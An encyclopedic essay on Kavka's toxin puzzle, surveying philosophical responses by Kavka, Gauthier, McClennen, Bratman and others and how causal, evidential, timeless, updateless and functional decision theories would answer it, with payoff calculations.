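# Kavka's Toxin Puzzle under Timeless and Updateless Decision Theory

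## The billionaire's offer and Kavka's argument that it cannot be won

The toxin puzzle is a thought experiment in the philosophy of action and in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Published by the American philosopher Gregory Kavka in 1983, it concerns a person who would gain a great deal by intending to do something unpleasant but nothing by actually doing it. Kavka thought that a rational person could hardly form such an intention. The philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen disagree and hold that going through with the unpleasant act can be rational. The puzzle also bears on two newer theories of choice, timeless and updateless decision theory, which assess the reasoning or policy behind an act instead of the act alone. The general question underlying the dispute is whether an agent can bind itself just by deciding.

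### The offer

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) asks you to imagine that an eccentric billionaire puts a vial of toxin in front of you. Drinking it would make you painfully ill for a day but would not threaten your life or have lasting effects, as your spouse, a biochemist, confirms. The billionaire will pay you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner, which you have no doubt works, will detect at midnight whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by 10 a.m. tomorrow, hours before the time for drinking. You need not drink to be paid, and you are free to change your mind once you have the money. Your daughter, a lawyer, has checked the documents.

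Kavka puts no price on the illness. Suppose that you would pay $10,000 to avoid it. There are then four ways things can turn out:

| | You drink | You leave the toxin |
|---|---|---|
| You intended to drink at midnight | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| You did not intend to drink | −$10,000 | $0 |

You would happily be sick for a day to become a millionaire, but the trouble starts when you plan how to get the money. Your first idea is to take the money and not drink the toxin, but if you are thinking that way at midnight, you do not intend to drink it. So perhaps you will really have to drink it. Yet by 10 a.m. you will know whether the money has arrived, and drinking the toxin that afternoon cannot change that. You might then decide to intend now and change your mind after midnight. That also fails, because nobody intends to do something while planning to back out of it, so at most you intend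 to form the intention.

Your son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests that you give yourself an independent reason to drink. You could promise someone who would never release you from the promise. You could sign away all your assets, the million included, to your least favourite political party if you fail to drink, or hire a hitman to kill you in that case. Your daughter reads the contract again and finds that it forbids all such outside incentives, as well as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention and forgetting the main facts of the case. A promise to yourself might help if you took pride in never breaking one, but you don't.

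You might still hope that drinking and winning go together in some way you have overlooked. If past winners were the people who drank, you might persuade yourself that drinking is necessary to win. But your nephew, a private investigator, discovers that you are the first to receive the offer (or, in Kavka's variant, that past winners drank less often than past losers). As midnight approaches, you grit your teeth and mutter that you will drink the stuff. Kavka ends the story there without revealing whether this works. He concludes that without exotic tricks you cannot form the intention to drink, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. Later summaries tend to omit that qualification.

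### Reasons to intend and reasons to drink

Kavka takes an intention to be a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting, by which he means features of the act, or of its possible consequences, that the agent values. Drinking the toxin has no such reasons in its favour. If an intention were instead a command you give yourself, you could simply issue it at midnight. He argues that reasons for action constrain what we can intend much as evidence constrains what we can believe. If someone offered you a million dollars to believe that the Moon is hollow, you would have a strong motive to believe it but no more evidence than before.

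Kavka adds that reasons for intending and reasons for acting can differ. Usually we want to intend something because we want to do it. Here the million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink, but you have no reason to drink. We judge an intention partly by the consequences of having it and partly by whether the intended act is rational. When those two standards conflict, you cannot be fully rational. The act or the intention may be irrational, or you may be irrational in some other way, such as by giving up your correct belief that the money does not depend on drinking.

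Kavka had met this conflict five years earlier, in work on nuclear weapons. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because leaks or espionage would probably expose a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent civilians and might even add enough fallout to destroy the human race, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. But the intention would very likely prevent the attack. Kavka called such effects autonomous, because they do not depend on anyone carrying out the intention. He concluded that forming the intention could be right although acting on it would be wrong, and that a rational and morally good agent could not form it. Such an agent could pledge to retaliate, but the pledge would only be an attempt at intending, since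 any disposition it produced would conflict with his own view of the reasons. He could instead corrupt himself, for instance by starting a programme of re-education that he expects to change his values.

The toxin case grew out of a conversation about that paper with the philosopher Tyler Burge. It removes the moral stakes and makes the intention unconditional. The nation intends to retaliate if the enemy attacks, so it never has to act if the threat succeeds, whereas the afternoon for drinking the toxin arrives whatever happens.

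### The argument step by step

Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, lays Kavka's reasoning out in seven steps, which come to this:

1. Nothing you do tomorrow afternoon affects whether you have won, because by then you have either won or lost.
2. So tomorrow afternoon you will have no good reason to drink.
3. You will also have a substantial reason not to drink, namely the pain.
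4. You recognise all this tonight.
5. You cannot intend an act that you rightly believe to be fundamentally irrational, one with no good reason for it and a substantial reason against it.
6. So you cannot form the intention tonight.
7. So you cannot win the money.

Critics most often attack the move from step 1 to step 2. Step 1 excludes only forward-looking reasons for drinking that involve the money, while step 2 excludes every good reason. There might be a backward-looking reason, based on something before the act, as a past promise is a reason for keeping it. Gauthier and McClennen reject the inference because they hold that the plan you adopted can make drinking rational. Levy calls this the Rationalist Solution and thinks it fails. Timeless and updateless decision theory challenge the same early steps differently, because under them the causal effects of drinking don't determine whether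 to drink. The billionaire bans penalties and hitmen because they would supply a new reason to drink and so make step 2 false. An agent that could remake its own dispositions might escape the argument at step 5.

One argument that the offer can be won is that intending to drink is rational, and a rational person can do what is rational. On this argument, the intention is rational because, even if it made drinking certain, you would end up with $990,000 instead of nothing. Levy grants that the intention is rational but denies that it is therefore possible, which is the inference the puzzle puts in doubt.

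Step 5 has critics too. Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, invents a man called Ted, whom an evil genius will cause to drink any non-fatal liquid toxin in his vicinity unless he is going to drink it intentionally anyway. Ted also never loses an intention unless he deliberately gives it up. When the billionaire makes his offer, Ted reasons that he is going to drink the toxin in any case and may as well intend to. He knows he has no reason to drink it, but he also has no reason to abandon the intention, because abandoning it would not spare him the illness, so he keeps it and wins the money. Mele infers that intentions need not rest on reasons for the act. On his account, the rest of us fail because we are convinced that when the afternoon comes we will not even try to drink.

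Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, accepts that Ted can win but looks for a deeper explanation than a belief about trying. He separates normative reasons, which justify an act, from motivating reasons, which explain it by showing what moved the agent. His principle is that you cannot form an intention through deliberation if you believe that, when the time comes, you will have no motivating reason that could explain your doing the thing on purpose. He argues that requiring justification would be too strict, since weak-willed people regularly intend things they do not think justified. He also rejects the view that only reasons for an act can lead someone to intend it, because people sometimes settle a question early just to get it off their minds, a benefit of deciding that has little to do with the act they choose. Even in these cases, the agent can make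 some sense of the later act in terms of motives. An ordinary person who looks ahead to the afternoon sees no motive at all for drinking, and Rudy-Hiller thinks this is why they are convinced they will not try.

Ted, by contrast, can explain that he drinks because he intends to and has no reason to revoke the intention. This makes the account vulnerable, because if Ted's intention can be its own motivating reason, yours might be too. Rudy-Hiller allows that ordinary people sometimes act out of sheer wilfulness, merely because they have decided to. Someone who knew this about himself could foresee a motive for drinking, and the principle would no longer prevent him from winning the money. Kavka excludes one such person, the man who is proud of his promises to himself, by stipulating that you are not like him. Rudy-Hiller therefore explains only why the offer defeats people who expect to reconsider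 in the afternoon and act on what they conclude. Most of us are like that, but the explanation concerns a kind of agent and perhaps not intention as such.

Whether anyone could win the prize remains an open question. Three experiments in *Toxic intentions* (2024) indicate that people consider intentions as voluntary as decisions, and that the ordinary concept of intention does not include the constraint Kavka described. This counts against him if he was analysing the everyday concept, but it is weaker evidence about whether anyone could pass the scan. In *Intentions, action, and reasons. A new look at the Toxin Puzzle*, Semerani (2025) finds none of the standard explanations persuasive and describes an odd pattern that they don't explain. We can intend to do things that we have reasons against, and a benefit of intending can lead us to intend something that we have no particular reason to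 do, yet such a benefit apparently cannot get us to intend something that we have reasons against.

### What causal and evidential decision theory recommend

Steps 1 to 3 assume some view of what makes an act rational, and causal decision theory (CDT) fits them best. On CDT, an agent should choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), favours the act that would be the best news, given what the act indicates about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the contrast as one between efficacy and auspiciousness.

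The two theories give different answers to Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted you would take both.

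Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100. On EDT, you treat your choice as evidence about the contents of the opaque box. Taking one box then has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so EDT recommends taking one. On CDT, your choice can't affect the contents, so the probability *p* that the opaque box is full is the same whichever you choose. Taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more for any value of *p*, so CDT recommends taking both.

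The same reasoning applies to the toxin. Let *p* now be the probability that you have the million. In the afternoon, leaving the toxin is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and drinking it is worth $10,000 less. By then you have seen your bank balance, so *p* is 1 or 0, and the difference is $10,000 either way. Under CDT, you should not drink. The same is true under EDT once you know the balance, because drinking gives you no further evidence about the money and makes you ill for a day. If you had not looked, drinking might have been evidence that you had intended at midnight to drink and been paid. That was the hope behind the search for past winners, but in the variant where winners drank less often than losers, drinking would be evidence that you had not been paid.

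A defender of CDT can admit that being the sort of person who drinks would be advantageous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the parallel position on Newcomb's problem, that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box even though taking one box is not rational. Spohn departs from the usual verdict in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, arguing that CDT itself can justify both taking one box and drinking the toxin if the agent's model of the situation includes how his own beliefs, desires and intentions cause his acts.

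Kavka's puzzle resembles Newcomb's problem, but its scanner detects an intention rather than predicting an act. If Newcomb's predictor never errs, nobody who takes both boxes finds the million. By contrast, even if Kavka's scanner never errs, you could sincerely intend at midnight to drink the toxin, receive the money, then change your mind over lunch and not drink. You could not get the $1,000,000 if you were already planning at midnight to change your mind. How closely payment is tied to drinking therefore depends on how reliably you act on your intentions. For an agent that always carries out its intentions, detecting the intention amounts to predicting the act, and the afternoon's choice becomes something like Newcomb's problem with the opaque box already open.

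## Gauthier's and McClennen's arguments for drinking

Gauthier agrees with Kavka that drinking the toxin does you no good once the time comes to drink it. He also agrees that a rational person who knows himself cannot intend an act that he expects to have sufficient reason not to do. But he thinks something must be wrong with an account of rationality if rational people who follow it miss out on a million dollars they could have had for a day's illness. McClennen also concludes that drinking is rational, by asking how a person's choices at different times should fit together.

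### Judging a way of deliberating by its results

Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) begins with a story about two farmers, adapted from the philosopher David Hume. Your crops will be ready next week and your neighbour's in two weeks, and you would both do better harvesting together than alone. She will help you if she expects you to help her. But you are retiring to Florida after the harvest and have no particular feelings about her, so once she has helped you, you would lose by helping her and gain nothing. If you judge each act only by what will follow from it, you won't help her. You know this now, so you can't sincerely assure her that you will. You can't deceive her either, because she is a good judge of sincerity and you are a poor liar, so you both harvest alone.

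Gauthier rejects the response that you have done as well as a rational person can and that people who care more about keeping their word are just luckier. He rejects it because being rational does not limit what you can do in the way a weak back does. A rational person chooses among the acts open to her based on her reasons. If those reasons come from the aim that her life go as well as possible, it is troubling that following them correctly makes it go worse than it could.

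Another response is that you should talk yourself into the false belief that returning help is rational, so it can be rational to make yourself irrational. Gauthier thinks this idea is appealing because of a parallel with belief. A false belief can be useful, so perhaps a useful way of deliberating can lead to irrational acts. But truth is a standard for beliefs that does not depend on how we form them, and Gauthier sees no reason to think that acts have a comparable standard. He therefore evaluates ways of deliberating first. A way of deliberating is rational if using it makes your life go as well as possible, counting both the acts it leads you to choose and the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it, even when another act would serve you better at the time.

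Gauthier claims that on his opponents' account, but not on his own, deliberating rationally can defeat the aim it is supposed to serve. He considers this a defect but does not accuse them of inconsistency.

### Which commitments to keep

Gauthier still needs a rule for when an earlier commitment should restrict a later choice. He calls a later act "intentionally compatible" with your earlier acts if you could have performed each earlier act while consciously intending to perform the later one. For example, refusing to help your neighbour is not compatible with having sincerely assured her that you would.

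Allowing only acts compatible with your commitments would be too strict. Suppose you promise unconditionally to meet someone tomorrow, forgetting that you need the time to prepare for an important interview. If the meeting matters little to either of you, you should break the promise. Gauthier then considers letting only rational commitments restrict you, but this is too lax. Suppose you offer $100 for an object when you should have known that its owner would take $50. He hands it over, and he can neither make you pay nor damage your reputation. Your offer was irrationally high, so this rule would let you keep the money. But a seller who knew that you paid only if you still thought your offer was the best you could have made would not deal with you, and you would go without an object worth $100 to you.

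His solution is to compare keeping the commitment with never having made one. If you expect keeping it to leave you at least as well off, you should choose the best act compatible with it. If you expect to be worse off, the commitment was foolish and you may do whatever is now best. By this test, you should pay the $100, because having the object at that price is no worse than having made no offer. You may skip the meeting, because you would have done better to promise nothing.

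In Gauthier's version of the toxin puzzle, a wealthy scholar who is shrewd at detecting intentions replaces the scanner. Gauthier argues that you should drink because forming the intention and carrying it out leaves you with $990,000, whereas without the intention you would have had nothing. Not drinking would be worth $1,000,000, but it is incompatible with the intention that won you the money. Because drinking will be rational tomorrow, you can intend it tonight.

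Gauthier answers those who find this mad by describing a machine. You lie tied to a couch all night with a tube in your mouth, and a timer releases the toxin at eight in the morning. If the scholar accepted this as evidence of your intention, the million would be worth a bad night and a day's illness. Gauthier says that simply making up your mind to drink would surely be better still, because it would spare you the night. His opponent can agree that making up your mind would be rational if you could do it, but still deny that drinking would be. Someone tied to a couch never has to choose to drink. Gauthier anticipates this reply and returns to his original complaint that his opponent's rational agent has to outwit her own rationality. He thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

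### Why failed threats are different

You have to decide whether to keep an assurance if it succeeds, but you have to decide whether to carry out a threat only if it fails. Gauthier illustrates this with two farms on a lane. You and your neighbour, who lives further along, have maintained your stretch together. She now plans to stop, knowing that you need the lane and will maintain it alone. You threaten to let it fall into disrepair, and she stops anyway. Carrying out the threat would leave you with a ruined lane, which is worse for you than maintaining it alone, as you would have done if you had never threatened her. The commitment therefore fails the test, and because you can't rationally carry out the threat, you can't sincerely make it either.

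This result overturned Gauthier's earlier defence of nuclear deterrence. *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (MacIntosh 2013) contrasts Gauthier's 1984 and 1994 theories. Under the 1984 theory, you should form an intention if forming it has the highest expected value, and you should carry it out because it was the best one to form. Under the 1994 theory, you must also expect, when the time comes to act, that you will still be better off than if you had never formed it. Under both theories, you should drink the toxin, because you know at midnight what your situation will be in the afternoon.

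They differ over gambles. In one of Gauthier's examples, exchanging help with someone has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 8 to you and a 20 per cent chance of being worth nothing, while going without help is worth 5. The exchange has an expected value of 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, so an assurance looks worth giving. But if you are unlucky, keeping it leaves you with 0 instead of 5, and under the 1994 test you should break it. You could sincerely promise to return the help only if your luck holds, but that promise is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to the other person, who gets 9 by not helping you, so she declines. MacIntosh points out a similar oddity about deterrence. People who want to make a terrible harm less likely cannot rationally deter it, because they are so averse to harm. His remedy is for the agent to first change what she cares about, so that carrying out the commitment serves her new aims. This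 resembles the self-corruption that Kavka described in his paper on deterrence.

In the last third of the paper, Gauthier recovers some of these commitments by treating them as parts of policies. A firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. One act of retaliation may lose it money, but the firm should compare its position with where it would be if it had never had the policy, and the policy may have earned it many times what the retaliation loses. The same reasoning allows some risky assurances, but not what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring utter disaster on the person who carried it out, because that disaster would outweigh everything the policy had gained or could be expected to gain.

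Gauthier concedes that no account of reasons can ensure that your life goes best as judged from every point in time. A sincere apocalyptic threat might have saved you from serious misfortune, but on his account you could not make one. This weakens his main argument, because he objected to the usual view for sometimes making rationality a hindrance, and his own view does the same, though less often. The choice between the two views then depends partly on how much the remaining cases matter. In the toxin puzzle, an agent who follows his view wins the money.

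### McClennen's resolute choice

McClennen discusses the toxin in his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), but a later paper gives a compact statement of the theory behind his answer. McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, uses a tree with two choices, one after the other. The toxin puzzle has this form:

```
Midnight
 |-- do not adopt the plan to drink ........ $0
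 |-- adopt the plan to drink, and be paid
      |
      Afternoon
       |-- drink ........................... $990,000
       |-- leave the toxin ................. $1,000,000
```

A myopic chooser adopts a plan without asking whether he will follow it. He would plan to drink the toxin and then not drink it. In Kavka's story, he would win the $1,000,000 if he could somehow fail to notice at midnight what he would do in the afternoon. McClennen's version removes this possibility, because his machine also tests whether the chooser is able to carry out the plan.

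A sophisticated chooser works backwards from the last choice. In the afternoon she would prefer $1,000,000 to $990,000, so she would not drink the toxin. She concludes that she can't follow a plan to drink, so she does not adopt one and gets nothing. Ulysses is sophisticated when he foresees that he will want to steer towards the Sirens and has his crew tie him to the mast, but the billionaire forbids arrangements like that. A resolute chooser adopts the plan with the best outcome she can reach and then carries it out, so she drinks and ends up with $990,000.

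Sophisticated choice depends on an assumption that McClennen calls separability. If you found yourself with a million dollars and a vial of toxin, and had made no earlier plan, you would not drink the toxin. Separability requires you to make the same choice on the afternoon in Kavka's story, because your options and their outcomes are the same. McClennen rejects this requirement. He still thinks that choices should be based on preferences about outcomes, but he evaluates the outcome of the whole plan. In his view, someone who accepts separability cannot cooperate with her future self, and can only predict what that self will do and adjust to it.

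This leaves the question of why the later self should cooperate. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, the plan has to be defensible both when you make it and when you carry it out. Drinking partly meets that condition, because both at midnight and in the afternoon you prefer $990,000 to the nothing that sophisticated choice would have brought you. But in the afternoon you can also have $1,000,000 by not drinking, and the midnight self can no longer offer anything in return for giving up the difference.

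Jaffray's *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) raises this as a doubt about whether resolute choice is psychologically feasible. In game theory, sophisticated choice results when a person's successive selves do not cooperate. Jaffray suggests that cooperation may be easier between them than between strangers, because they share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another. He then assumes that they can cooperate to some extent and works out procedures for choosing plans. That assumption is reasonable for designing a decision aid, but it does not explain how a person who already has the money would bring himself to drink. If he foresees at midnight that he won't drink, being unable to hide his intentions from himself makes matters worse.

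### Does a good plan make the act rational?

Drinking might be irrational even if you could bring yourself to do it. Levy accepts that intending to drink and then drinking is a better course than doing neither. He first considers a third course, in which you intend to drink, collect the money and then change your mind. Gauthier answers, like Kavka, that you cannot plan to do this. Levy's main objection is that comparing courses does not settle how the acts within them compare, and that in the afternoon not drinking the toxin is still better than drinking it.

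Gauthier replies that this is the wrong comparison, since we should judge the act by the course it belongs to. Levy asks why. If a course is rational because it has a better outcome than the alternative course, then it seems that an act should be rational only if it has a better outcome than the alternative act. A rational course could then contain an irrational act. Levy thinks Gauthier never rules this out, but this gives too little weight to Gauthier's argument about deliberation, which is meant to explain why acts should not be tested separately. Still, that argument shows at most that assessing acts through deliberation avoids some losses, not that the ordinary way of assessing them is mistaken.

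Parfit (2001) sharpens the objection in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. Suppose a demon rewarded people for believing that an act is rational only if the agent is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. The belief would be useful but false. Gauthier accepts that such a demon could make it rational to hold false beliefs about rationality, so the benefits of believing that drinking is rational cannot show that drinking is rational. He needs to claim that rationality itself consists in following the most beneficial way of deliberating, and Parfit tests that claim with an example.

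Parfit imagines that you are on a desert island with someone who tries to enslave you by threatening to explode a bomb. You protect yourself by becoming disposed to ignore threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow you both up unless you give him a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to ignore this threat. He later held that you should act on a disposition only if you still have reason to believe that acquiring it made your life go better. Parfit therefore adds that you would have died some time ago without this disposition, so it has done you more good than harm even if it kills you now. Gauthier's revised view still implies that you should keep the coconut and die, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach.

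Gauthier could require instead that the disposition be in your interests now. But by the afternoon the intention to drink has already won you the money, and keeping that intention only makes you ill. To defend drinking, he has to let past benefits count, and then it is hard to avoid the conclusion that dying for a coconut is rational. The test in *Assure and Threaten* faces the same difficulty, because it compares keeping a commitment with never having made it. Gauthier has some room to reply, because he allows that you may reasonably change your mind if circumstances turn out significantly different from those you expected. The coconut case involves bad luck, whereas the illness from the toxin is exactly what you agreed to bear. But he leaves the details of that exception for another occasion.

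Parfit also argues that an advantageous policy may require only the intention, with the act as an unwelcome side effect. The toxin puzzle is such a case, since the billionaire pays for the intention. We can think it good that you are going to drink and still think that drinking is irrational. Gauthier has to reply that a rational person can't have the intention without believing that the act will be rational.

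Mele challenges that reply with Ted, who will drink any nearby toxin whether he intends to or not. Mele argues that Ted's intention at midnight is rational. Drinking may not be irrational for Ted, since he cannot avoid it, but his earlier intention does not give him a reason to drink. If Mele says he turned on his computer because he intended to, you learn that it wasn't an accident, but you don't learn his reason. Ted's case suggests that someone can win the money without Gauthier's theory being true. Gauthier could answer that Ted expects to drink because an evil genius will make sure he does, while the rest of us can expect to drink only if we think we will have sufficient reason. That would preserve his argument for ordinary people, though not for every possible agent.

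### Bratman on sticking to a plan

Michael Bratman agrees with McClennen that plans should constrain our later choices to some degree. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman 1992) explains that we form intentions about the future because we have limited time to deliberate and need to coordinate our activities with one another and with what we will do later. Intentions would be useless for this if we kept reconsidering them. Suppose you have decided to go to the theatre and find that the tickets cost more than you expected. You might now prefer a concert, but working that out takes time and could upset other plans. Mostly we rely on habits to determine when we reconsider. If those habits serve our desires well enough in the long run, it is reasonable to follow them, even in some cases where reconsidering would have changed our minds.

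McClennen thinks this reasoning leads to drinking. He sees the puzzle as a coordination problem between your self this evening and your self tomorrow, which a habit of sticking to the plan would solve, making you rich. Bratman replies with an objection that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised against rule utilitarianism, the view that we should follow the rules with the best consequences. Smart called it rule worship to follow a rule for the sake of its consequences when you clearly see that breaking it this time would have better ones. Bratman therefore makes an exception to this habit when it is obvious that you would do better to reconsider, unless you have a special reason to distrust your judgement. In the afternoon, it is obvious that you would do better not to drink.

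Bratman does think it is sometimes rational to stick to a plan against your current preference. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005), he describes someone who has a policy of drinking only one glass of wine at dinner so that he can work afterwards. When offered a second glass, he prefers to have it just this once. Refusing can still be rational, because he knows he would later regret drinking it and be glad if he had refused. An MIT OpenCourseWare handout calls this the no-regret condition.

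Bratman's condition does not seem to support drinking the toxin. If you don't drink it, you will have your money and your health, and you will have nothing to regret. If you drink it, you will be ill for no further gain. As Gauthier and McClennen would point out, you might still be glad that you were the kind of person who drinks, but that compares you with someone who never won the money, while Bratman's condition compares sticking to the plan with abandoning it.

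Bratman restricts his conclusion to reflective agents, meaning those who seek a justification both for their rules and for their particular acts. Someone designing an artificial planner with limited resources can instead work out which general strategy for reconsidering plans has the best results and build it into the machine, without having to justify each act separately. Bratman conjectures that resolute choice might be the right strategy to build in for some kinds of cases, even though it would be bad advice for a person deciding whether to drink.

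## What timeless and updateless decision theory recommend

Gauthier and McClennen both defend drinking by appealing to an intention you formed or a plan you adopted the night before. Timeless and updateless decision theory can recommend drinking without relying on either. On these theories, the midnight scan and the afternoon choice both depend on how you reason, so in the afternoon you should still treat the payment as depending on your choice.

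Few works treat the toxin puzzle directly along these lines. Spohn concludes that you should drink the toxin. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, finds that the calculation favours drinking but calls the act irrational. The verdicts of TDT, UDT and FDT are inferences from how the theories define a good choice and handle similar problems.

### The three theories

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) treats a decision as the output of a computation that may run in more than one place. His shorter outline, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, uses the example of two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both multiplying 123 by 456. If you learn that the one on Mars shows 56,088, you know what the one on Venus shows, although no signal has passed between them. Your decision and an accurate prediction of it are linked in much the same way. Under TDT,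 you therefore choose as though you were fixing the output of your computation wherever anyone runs or predicts it. When a TDT agent imagines acting differently, it lets the prediction change too, whereas a CDT agent holds the prediction fixed.

Suppose the scanner detects what your reasoning will lead you to do in the afternoon. The billionaire then pays you only if your reasoning will lead you to drink the toxin. TDT recommends drinking because it yields $990,000 rather than nothing. A TDT agent also believes it has a good reason to drink, so Kavka's constraint on intentions doesn't stop it from intending to.

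UDT, which Wei Dai proposed on the forum Less Wrong in 2009, recommends the policy with the highest expected value, calculated with the probabilities you had before you observed anything. A policy may prescribe different acts for different observations, so you can still respond to what you see. But you keep a possibility in the calculation even after you have seen that it didn't happen.

A case called counterfactual mugging shows the effect. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts you would have paid on tails. You learn that it landed tails. Paying now gains you nothing, but before the toss a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so UDT tells you to pay.

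*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) develops the same line of thought. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains that a CDT agent considers what would happen if it chose an option, while an FDT agent considers what would happen if that option were the right choice according to FDT. For simplicity, Yudkowsky and Soares write as if the agent chooses single acts, but they prefer a version that chooses policies, which brings FDT very close to UDT.

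### What each policy is worth

Let *q* be the probability that the scanner is right, whether or not you are going to drink, and let the illness again cost you $10,000. If you always drink, you get the million with probability *q* and are ill in any case. If you never drink, you get the million only when the scanner makes a mistake. A third policy is to drink only if the money has arrived. If the billionaire accepts that as intending to drink, the values are:

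| Policy | Expected value in dollars | With *q* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Always drink | 1,000,000*q* − 10,000 | $980,000 |
| Never drink | 1,000,000(1 − *q*) | $10,000 |
| Drink only if paid | 990,000*q* | $980,100 |

Always drinking beats never drinking when *q* is above 0.505, so the scanner only has to be slightly better than a coin toss. The threshold is low because the illness is only as bad as losing one per cent of the prize, so drinking is worthwhile if being someone who drinks raises your chance of payment by more than one percentage point. The threshold for drinking only if paid is about 0.5025.

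Wapner uses almost the same formulas, with a lie detector that tests what you say about your intention. In his example, the prize is worth 1,000,000, the illness is a loss of 100,000, and the detector classes a true statement as true 90 per cent of the time. Intending to drink and saying so is then worth 800,000, while the best option without the intention is worth 200,000. He still rejects the first option, for Kavka's reason that drinking comes too late to affect the payment, and concludes that you should lie and hope the detector misses it. A UDT agent accepts his arithmetic but does not recalculate after the test.

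It is unclear whether "drink only if paid" counts as the intention the billionaire wants. He asks you to intend to drink tomorrow afternoon and states no condition, and someone who intends to go for a walk if it stays dry has not yet decided to go for a walk. Even a perfect scanner would not settle this, because either result would turn out to be correct. If it detects an intention to drink, you get the money and drink, and if it detects none, you get nothing and don't drink.

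The billionaire would have to say whether intending to drink only if you find the money in your account counts as intending to drink. If it counts, it is a better policy than always drinking, because you avoid drinking when the scanner wrongly fails you. If it doesn't count, you would get the money only if the scanner made a mistake, and you would then make yourself ill. That is worse than never drinking, so UDT recommends always drinking. On both interpretations, a UDT agent that finds the million in its account drinks, provided that the scanner is accurate enough.

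### Whether the scan tracks the act

These calculations assume that the midnight reading tracks what you will do in the afternoon. Wapner builds this in by subtracting the cost of the illness from the payoff of everyone who intends to drink. If you could instead show the scanner exactly what it looks for and then not drink the toxin, UDT would recommend doing so, because that would be worth 1,000,000*q*, which is $10,000 more than always drinking. UDT recommends drinking only if a policy of not drinking would make payment less likely, and it gives no weight to keeping an intention for its own sake.

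An unplanned change of mind, which Kavka's terms allow, could also make your act differ from the scanner's reading. If the change follows predictably from how you reason, a good enough scanner could detect that at midnight. If nobody could have foreseen it, the reading predicts the act less reliably, and the case for drinking weakens just as it does when the scanner makes more mistakes.

Yudkowsky rules out a gap between what you resolve and what you do in Newcomb's problem. He recalls a rabbi who avoided a red light by driving through a petrol station, and who thought this acceptable as long as he meant to buy petrol when he turned in and then changed his mind. Yudkowsky assumes that this would not fool the predictor, and he treats what you end up doing as your decision, whatever you resolved along the way. Kavka's billionaire, however, pays for what you have resolved by midnight. If his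 scanner would have detected an intention to buy petrol in the rabbi, TDT gives you no reason to drink.

The same issue determines whether the offer is what Yudkowsky and Soares call a fair problem, one in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. They think FDT does at least as well as its rivals in fair problems where the agent's beliefs are accurate, but not in every problem. For example, a mind reader could give people a million dollars for following EDT. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor doesn't care why you take one box.

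Kavka's offer is fair in this sense if the scanner picks out the people who will drink. If it looks for a particular mental state, such as a feeling of resolve, it might fail an FDT agent that was certain to drink and pass a person who would change his mind. The offer would then be closer to a case of Yudkowsky's in which a superintelligence will kill your daughter unless you choose between two boxes by alphabetical order. You would have good reason to change how you think, if you could, but failing the test would not show that you reason badly. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no formal definition of fairness. The toxin puzzle is a hard case for their informal definition because an intention is partly a mental state and partly a sign of what someone will do.

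### Drinking when you can see the money

By the afternoon you know your bank balance. This doesn't affect a UDT agent's decision, but a TDT agent updates on what it learns, so one might expect it to treat the money as settled and not drink the toxin, as CDT and EDT agents do.

Parfit's hitchhiker is a good test because, as in the toxin puzzle, the benefit comes before the act. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, you are dying in the desert, and a driver will take you to the city only if you will pay her $1,000 when you arrive. She cannot make you pay, but she detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Dying would be as bad for you as losing $1,000,000. Once you are in the city, paying gains you nothing, so CDT and EDT agents would refuse. Because they know they would refuse, they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them behind.

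*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists the hitchhiker among the problems that TDT solves, so a TDT agent must pay even though it knows it is already safe. It pays because it first takes as given the facts that make it the reasoner it is, and then works out what would follow from each output its reasoning might have. The rescue depends on that output through the driver's judgement, so the agent does not hold the rescue fixed. In the toxin puzzle, the million depends on the agent's output through the scanner, so a TDT agent that can see the money should still drink. In counterfactual mugging, the coin does not depend on the agent's output, so a TDT agent treats tails as settled and keeps its $100, while a UDT agent pays.

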